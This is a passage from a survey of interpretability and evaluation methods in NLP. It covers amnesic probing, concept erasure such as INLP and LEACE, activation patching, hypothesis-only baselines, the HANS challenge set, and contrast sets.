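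For the removal they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender bias from word embeddings. If $W$ is the weight matrix of a linear probe, its null space is the set of hidden states $h$ to which the probe gives a score of zero for every label, leaving aside the constants it adds:

$$N(W) = \{h : Wh = 0\}$$

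A probe has nothing to go on if the states all lie in its null space. The matrix that moves each state to the nearest point there is

$$P = I - W^{+}W$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, a kind of inverse that exists even for matrices that are not square. With a single row of weights $w$, this comes down to $Ph = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$. If $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the probe's score is 10. The projected state is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and its score is $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

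One projection disables one probe, but a new probe can often find the property in other directions. So the procedure repeats:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project all the states onto the null space of its weights.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states, project again, and go on until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
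4. Pass the final states, $P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h$, to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare the predictions with the original ones.

A fall in accuracy could have causes that have nothing to do with the property, and Elazar and colleagues added two controls. Any damage to a hidden state might hurt prediction, so they also removed the same number of random directions. And INLP might remove other information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position. To check this, they gave the correct label back as 32 extra numbers and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to account for the damage. (They call this check selectivity, but it is not Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

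They tested six properties. In the first experiment, BERT had access to every word and only had to reproduce it, which it did about 94% of the time. The last three columns give its accuracy after each change.

| Property (number of labels) | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Property removed | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
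| Fine part of speech (45) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity (19) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The results suggest that BERT uses coarse part of speech. BERT lost 32 points when this property was removed but fewer than five when random directions were removed, and it recovered when the label was given back. A probe also predicted phrase boundaries well above the 59% or so expected from guessing, yet BERT did slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT no longer needs phrase boundaries by the last layer. Removing them from the middle layers did hurt prediction somewhat when the word was hidden from BERT.

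Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was only about 0.09. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe predicts accurately.

The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions and INLP removed 738 of them, so random removal did almost as much damage. In a second experiment, a placeholder hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the states have, and accuracy fell to 4.7% with both INLP and random removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words. That may be true, but removing so many directions would almost certainly have hurt accuracy this much even if it weren't.

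The hidden-word experiment shows more about how BERT uses part of speech. When this information was removed, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 places where a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark belonged, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. BERT apparently uses part of speech to determine when to predict a small grammatical word. This finding is closer to an explanation than a drop in accuracy is, because it identifies what the model uses the property for.

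Elazar and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far BERT's whole distribution over possible words shifted. Removing coarse part of speech produced a divergence of 3.21, compared with 0.36 for removing random directions. This measure compares the model's predictions before and after the removal and needs no gold label for the predicted word, so it avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations by gold labels.

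The layers where a property is easy to read can also differ from the layers where the model depends on it. Earlier probing work on a larger version of BERT had placed part of speech in the early layers. When BERT had access to every word, removing part of speech lowered performance most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points.

### A nudge instead of a removal

Two years earlier, a different intervention had led to a more favourable view of probes. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how a recurrent language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the model has to retain the singular number of "estimate" until it reaches the verb. They trained probes to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's memory were right 91% of the time when the model went on to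 choose the correct verb form, and 65% of the time when it did not. When the model chose the wrong form, the number information was often already faulty at the subject.

So they stopped the model just after the subject, computed the probe's error $E$ against the correct number, and moved the state a little in the direction that reduced it:

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

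They then ran the model on the rest of the sentence. For the sentence about the estimate, the model had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the nudge, it scored "suggests" clearly higher, and its scores for the words in between barely changed. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues took this as evidence that their probes had found features the model uses.

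The percentage gains represent only a few sentences. The nudge repaired a net three of the 41 natural sentences and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. The paper did not compare it with random nudges of the same size, though those seem unlikely to consistently favour the right verb form.

The two studies' conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary. Giulianelli and colleagues found one probe that had identified a feature the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that not every successful probe does. Elazar and colleagues' results for part of speech also show the model using the property.

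The study designs also explain why Giulianelli and colleagues got more positive results. They tested agreement, which depends on grammatical number, whereas a model can predict most words without marking where phrases end. Their nudge made hardly any difference to word prediction in general. They also intervened early in the sentence, when much of the processing was still to come, while the main amnesic experiments intervened after the last layer, too late to detect anything BERT had used before then. Finally, removal tests whether the model needs a property, while a nudge tests whether the model responds to it, and a model might respond to a strong artificial signal that it normally ignores.

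*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), which Giulianelli also co-authored, probes two recent models and makes no causal claims from the scores. It treats probe accuracy only as a measure of whether a signal can be read, and cites the 2018 nudge as the kind of experiment that could establish more.

### What linear removal leaves and what it destroys

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it for 35 rounds on the embeddings of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered the association 85.0% of the time. BERT's later layers are also nonlinear, and Elazar and colleagues found that they can often recover a removed property too. After they removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with every word visible,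 probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The problem is less serious when the property is removed after the last layer, since they treat the step from there to word scores as linear.

The opposite worry is that INLP removes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic experiments and compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean Projection takes the average hidden state for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It needs only one direction per label, which came to 12 for coarse part of speech, compared with 240 for INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection of this kind could block linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of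 INLP and disturbed the similarities between words less.

The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before any removal. The figure after the slash is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | INLP / random | Mean Projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
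| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule there was no evidence that the model used those two. INLP had needed more directions than in the original study (765 instead of 585 for fine part of speech), and removing that many at random leaves almost nothing of the state. With the newer methods, all three properties passed the control, but removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study. The results still support the qualitative claim that BERT uses these properties, and the evidence for grammatical relations is now stronger than it was in 2020. But the original effect sizes were too large, because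 most of the damage came from removing other information.

LEACE, the third method, comes with a proof. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. The reason is that a linear classifier's average output for a label depends only on the average state for that label. The theorem covers convex losses, which include the usual training objectives, and for these the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output. If the average states coincide, then, a constant guess does at least as well. Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by mean squared distance:

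$$r(h) = h - S^{+} Q S\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state over all labels. The matrix $S$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the component that reveals the property, which the formula subtracts from $h$. This method doesn't require training a probe or deciding when to stop.

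LEACE's guarantee still allows information about the property to remain in the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that is always 0 for adjectives, while for nouns it is 1 two times in three and −2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would leave the states unchanged, yet anyone could separate the two classes by checking whether the number is 0. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out in general terms that even a linear score can retain some information. In this example, the number itself ranks a random noun above a random adjective two times in three.

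There are partial remedies. *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn so that a later layer cannot reuse what an earlier one rebuilt. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network and uses its gradients to find what to remove. No method is guaranteed to remove everything about a property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues doubted that this is always possible, since networks may not store a property like part of speech separately enough. Smaller effects are therefore ambiguous too. LEACE may have damaged BERT less than INLP did because it spared unrelated information, or partly because it left more of the property in place. Accuracy recovered to about 97% once the labels were given back, which favours the first explanation.

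### Readable before the model can report it

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with the model's own account of its hidden states. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B a list of nine short numbered sentences. While the model processed the list, they added a large vector to the hidden states of every word in one sentence, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, a question with a chance accuracy of 11.1%. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the position where the model was about to answer.

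Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The early gap is a very clear case of a model encoding information that it does not use for the task, although the comparison was uneven, since the probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before the model was trained. In untrained networks, with a stronger disturbance and no question in the prompt, a probe could still locate the disturbance 21.5% of the time from a position 256 tokens after the list.

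Rubin and colleagues warn against concluding that the model learned to use the signal during training, because the finished model may find the sentence through some other trace of the disturbance. They created the signal by altering the hidden states, but did not test whether the answers got worse without the information the probe had used. Amnesic probing would add that test. Accuracy also depended on where the disturbance entered, dropping to 37.7% when they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Poor reporting in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report at all.

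### Planned rhymes

Ma and Rui (2026) did carry out both steps in *Where's the Plan?*. They asked whether language models choose a rhyme before starting the line that ends with it. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model wrote the second, which might end in "night". If the model plans ahead, the hidden state at the line break might already hold the rhyme.

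Taken alone, the results from linear probes trained on 1,000 couplets suggest that large Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models plan their rhymes at the line break. In the largest models tested from these families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. In the Gemma family, this advantage, measured at the layer where it was largest, grew from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

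Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on the same line ending in "fear", saved its hidden state at the line break, and put that state into the run with "fright". If the model takes its rhyme from the line break, the second line should now tend to rhyme with "fear". They did this for five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and also patched the last word of the first line. With all layers patched at once, this share of completions switched to the other rhyme:

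| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Eleven smaller models from the same families also stayed at or below 7% at the line break. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information there, and the others took it from the last word each time. Where probes scored well in other models, the line break probably just picks up information from the word before it, and nothing later in the model uses it.

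Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads. Patching only the route through these heads switched the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing the whole state at the best single layer switched it 63% of the time. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and the 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is far larger than that uncertainty.

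Probing does not use the model's output, whereas patching compares what the model wrote with what it writes when one hidden state is changed. Patching therefore supports a counterfactual claim, that Gemma would have chosen another rhyme if the state at the line break had been different, and this kind of claim makes an explanation causal. The claim still needs a control to show that the content of the change mattered. In Ma and Rui's tests at the last word, a blank state or one from an unrelated sentence hardly ever produced the other rhyme. The effect is also more specific than a fall in accuracy, which almost any damage can cause, because few kinds of damage would make the model rhyme with "fear".

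As with the nudge to verb number, a transplanted state might affect a model that doesn't normally use it, and Ma and Rui leave this possibility open. Their layer-by-layer results are evidence against it for Gemma. Up to about layer 30, changing the last word redirects the rhyme and changing the line break does little. After that, most of the influence shifts to the line break. Since Gemma still produces a rhyme, it must by then be getting the rhyme from somewhere other than the last word, and the line break is where a change still has an effect.

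## Inference models that could answer without reading the premise

Probing and patching need access to a model's hidden states. Other researchers have tried to work out how a model decides by looking only at its answers. Much of that work concerns natural language inference, the task Ravichander and colleagues used. The model labels each pair of premise and hypothesis as entailment, contradiction, or neutral if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

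The best-known datasets for the task are SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In SNLI the premises were photo captions, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, a worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For neutral, the worker added that the woman was supporting her family, and for contradiction, that the woman was not taking any money.

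### Labels from the hypothesis alone

In 2018 two groups found that the label could often be predicted from the hypothesis alone, even though it describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, where the most common label gets 35.4%, the classifier got 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and almost as much on new genres.

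Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a recurrent network on ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. To find words that gave the label away, they computed the share of a word's occurrences that fall under each label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

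Here $w$ is a word and $l$ is a label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses counted, always in one labeled contradiction. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction and "cat" scored 0.84. "Instrument" scored 0.90 for entailment, and "tall" scored 0.93 for neutral.

The likely cause is that the crowd workers were saving effort. A hypothesis that someone is sleeping contradicts a caption about almost any activity, and one about a cat contradicts the many captions about dogs. Replacing "guitar" with "instrument" is a quick way to write something that must be true. The instructions may also have contributed, since their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so the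 classifier must be combining many small clues rather than relying on any one word.

These patterns are annotation artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that they don't make any single item wrong, because a contradiction with "nobody" in it is still a contradiction. The problem is the mix of examples. A high score from the hypothesis alone can also have a less troubling cause. On a dataset about the roles people and things play in events, Poliak and colleagues got 86.6% with a hypothesis-only model, more than the best published model that used both sentences. Many of the dataset's hypotheses were like "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge.

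Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that models given the premise rely heavily on artifacts. They called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and hard if it did not. The best of three published models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. A model that used only the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier would score close to zero on the hard items, because they are by definition the ones that classifier got wrong. Artifacts may explain part of the 21-point gap, but the hard items could also be harder for other reasons.

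### What a partial-input baseline can miss

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on only part of each input. Like a probe, it is separate from the model that researchers want to understand. If it succeeds, the dataset contains a clue in that part of the input, but a model trained on complete inputs may or may not use that clue.

Failure is also easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI that was trivial to solve but that no partial-input baseline could crack. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gave the label:

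| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can learn the nine combinations of code words and label every example correctly without any inference.

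They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier got 70.1% right from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it also got the last noun of the premise. The extra word therefore eliminated a net 15% of the hypothesis-only errors. One of the corrected items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." Given the word "camera" as well, the classifier correctly chose contradiction. This was a sensible guess rather than an inference from the premise, apparently based on the fact that people in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

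### Three suspected heuristics

Some patterns are visible only when the premise and hypothesis are compared. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to predict entailment from this kind of overlap, and distinguished three heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence heuristic applies only if the words are next to each other and in the same order in the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, and the imbalance is greater for the two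 narrower heuristics.

They wrote HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for these heuristics. It is a challenge set, meaning a set of test items written to target one phenomenon or suspected shortcut. It has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer, and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

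For each heuristic, the table shows one template on which it fails, where N is a noun, V a verb and P a preposition. Each score is for BERT trained on MultiNLI and covers all the templates for that heuristic.

| Heuristic | Template on which it fails | Example | Score where heuristic is right | Score where heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The N₁ V the N₂ → The N₂ V the N₁ | "The senators mentioned the artist." does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators." | 95% | 16% |
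| Subsequence | The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V | "The managers near the scientist resigned." does not entail "The scientist resigned." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | The N₁ V₁, or the N₂ V₂ the N₃ → The N₂ V₂ the N₃ | "The judges resigned, or the athletes mentioned the author." does not entail "The athletes mentioned the author." | 98% | 16% |

The same BERT model scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. Three older models did even worse than BERT on most of the items where the heuristics fail.

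### From errors to a strategy

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, as it would if it relied on overlap, so it probably does rely on overlap. McCoy and colleagues are mostly careful to say only that the models behave as one would expect if they had adopted the heuristics. The strength of this inference depends on how well other explanations can be ruled out, and they examined several.

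The sentences may just be confusing. Ninety-five people tested online got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. The online participants did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment, so the heuristics probably didn't cause their mistakes.

BERT had probably encoded the grammar needed to tell who did what to whom, but did not use it for inference because its training data rarely required it to. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the MultiNLI training set. It then scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI.

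The retrained model could have memorised the templates, so the training was repeated with some of them left out. BERT still scored 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, which it had never got right before retraining. But on passive sentences where the correct answer was entailment, its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Every passive in the added training data had the answer non-entailment, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

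HANS alone cannot rule out that BERT answers "entailment" whenever sentences look unfamiliar. Every hypothesis in HANS is made of words from its premise, so there are no low-overlap pairs in the same style for comparison. In an earlier test described by McCoy and colleagues, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to ordinary hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct label. Their results also gave some evidence of a lexical overlap heuristic.

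Even if BERT does rely on overlap, the rule only approximates its behavior. A model that followed the rule strictly would score zero wherever the rule gives the wrong answer, but BERT got 39% on one kind of sentence with "and" and about 50% on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless". The scores also can't show which of the three heuristics BERT uses, because any pair that fits the constituent heuristic also fits the other two. The result may not hold if BERT is trained again. *UNMASK* (2026) trained it three times and got an average of 9.5% on the lexical overlap items where the answer is non-entailment, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

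So the error pattern supports a rough global explanation of BERT's behaviour, one that predicts its answers to new sentences of the same kinds. The retraining supports a causal claim about where the behaviour came from. Neither identifies the computation inside BERT that produces the behaviour.

### Changing the premise

HANS tests for a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) instead tested whether models ignore the premise, as the 2018 results had led people to suspect. The RoBERTa model they trained on hypotheses alone scored 70% on SNLI, and the one they trained on complete pairs scored 91%. They then picked test items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote the premise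 so that the correct label changed.

One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had her walking an ox in a green field, which made it a contradiction. In the edited premise she rides the ox through the Sahara, which makes it an entailment. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and now be wrong. There were 50 such edits for each change of label, and the full RoBERTa model had these scores:

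| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Average accuracy is 73%, compared with 16% for the word-counting model. Srikanth and Rudinger made another 300 edits for a related task, in which a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and RoBERTa got about 75% of those right. It clearly used the context most of the time. But Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, when it was 42% for neutral items changed to entailment, and the 73% average is well below the model's usual 91%. Artifacts may still have misled it on some items, although the edited pairs could also have been harder for other reasons.

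Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed as a remedy for gaps in test data, rely on similar edits. Writing them by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated a cruder version in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the model changed its answer. For example, if the new premise is "The dog barked", the label for a hypothesis about some men being shuffled around should become neutral.

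Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time, while those trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with weaker artifacts, did so at least 97% of the time. The MultiNLI figures suggest that some models ignore the premise, but a model could also read an unrelated premise and wrongly take it for a contradiction. The test can also miss reliance on lexical overlap, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Random pairs share few words, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would pass the test but fail HANS.

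These results show why a fault in a dataset and a shortcut in a model need separate tests. Partial-input baselines also do very well on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, yet models trained on the complete inputs changed their answers almost every time Elazar and colleagues swapped part of the input. The models apparently did not exploit the dataset's fault. To establish a shortcut, researchers have to change the clue, keep the correct answer the same and see whether the model's answer changes with the clue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to language models that judge where another AI system went wrong, moving a clue within the record of the system's actions while leaving the error in place. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the dispute over inference models as a sign that evaluation alone often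 cannot settle what a model understands.

### Newer models

The scores from 2018 and 2019 are out of date. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without examples or further training. It scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, where their own BERT models averaged 52%. *LOGicalThought* (2025) suggests that standard inference datasets may no longer be hard enough to separate strong models. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of 2026, so its 82% on HANS is a poor guide to their performance.

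However, newer models trained on the old data still behave the same way. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored only 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS items labelled non-entailment. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artifacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels from the hypothesis alone in datasets written by language models.

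A higher score on HANS can also be misleading. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The summaries exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o more likely to answer "non-entailment" whether or not that was correct.

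## Contrast sets for ten language datasets

HANS and the swapped premises each tested for a shortcut that researchers already suspected. Contrast sets can also catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues built them for ten existing datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to analysing grammar. They started with the abilities each dataset is supposed to test, and made small edits to its test items that change the right answer. A model that relies only on what the edit leaves unchanged will then get the answer wrong, whatever its shortcut is.

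### Definitions

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the gaps in a dataset with points on a plane, each with one of two labels. Suppose the true line between the labels has many bends, but the dataset has no points near most of them. A much simpler line then fits both the training and test points. Nobody can fill every gap, but a tester can pick one test point and check how the model labels the points near it.

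Most researchers use "decision boundary" for the line itself. Gardner and colleagues define it as the full set of inputs paired with their correct labels, since this also works for text, where there is no continuous space to draw a line in. The local decision boundary around a test item $x$ is the part of that set close to $x$:

$$B(x) = \{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby input, $y'$ is its correct label, $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the greatest distance that still counts as near. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from $B(x)$, usually one whose labels differ from the label of $x$. A model that predicts $\hat{y}(x')$ passes the set if

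$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. In practice nobody computes $d$. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge whether an edit is small but still makes a meaningful difference.

One of the ten datasets, MATRES, consists of news articles in which a model has to decide which of two events happened first. Here is one of its sentences with two edits (the dots stand for "as a NASA astronaut"):

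| Version | Sentence | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked …" | picked, then followed |
| Clauses swapped | "Once Colonel Collins was picked …, she followed a normal progression." | picked, then followed |
| "Once" changed to "before" | "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked …" | followed, then picked |

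A model that assumes events happen in the order the text mentions them gets both edits right and the original wrong. A model that always puts "picked" first gets the original and the first edit right, but not the second edit. Either model would have an accuracy of 67% on these three sentences and a contrast consistency of zero.

The edits have to be small so that any accidental clue in the original survives. If "normal progression" happened to go with one answer throughout the dataset, a model that had learned this would repeat that answer after "once" became "before". (Adversarial examples are nearly the opposite, since they change the model's answer while the correct one stays the same.)

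### Who wrote the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets. They should list the phenomena the dataset is meant to cover, then edit items from the test set with that list in mind. NLP researchers wrote all the edits for the ten datasets, and in most cases they had built the dataset themselves. Crowd workers would have been cheaper, but it is hard to explain to them what a dataset is for. Simple programs can paraphrase a sentence or replace words by rule, but a program usually could not change the right answer reliably unless it could already do the task.

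The writers also did not look at any model's answers while they worked. Several datasets of the time kept only items that an existing model got wrong. Gardner and colleagues object that this fits the test to the quirks of one model, when the aim is to find where the correct answers change. They accept trying a model on a handful of early edits to learn which phenomena are worth the time. They also acknowledge that contrast sets written long after a dataset's release, as theirs were, may reflect what the writers know about existing models.

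Most edits took between one and three minutes, so a set of 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours, or about a person-week. Times varied widely between datasets. Three people wrote and checked 947 questions for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, in about 16 hours. Another three took about 70 hours to produce 588 film reviews, or seven minutes a review. Sentences for grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes each.

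### The results in 2020

Gardner and colleagues then tested a model at or near the best published performance on each dataset. Most of these models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa or something similar, so the scores are now of historical interest.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 2.1 |
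| IMDb | Label a film review positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1 |
| MATRES | Decide which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| UD English | Find which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 1 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 1 |
| DROP | Answer questions about numbers and events in a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
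| Quoref | Answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect from one text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions from web searches | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| MC-TACO | Pick plausible answers about when and how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

The test scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP and Quoref, which use F1. F1 gives partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the gold answer.

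Every model did worse on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models had "overfit" to artifacts in the datasets, but the edited items could also have been harder or contained mistakes. To check this, team members who had not helped write the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for model |
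|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

This makes it unlikely that harder items explain the decline on IMDb. Quoref is less clear, because people lost almost half as many points as the model did. The check also left out DROP, where scores fell the most and editors had added reasoning steps to many of the questions.

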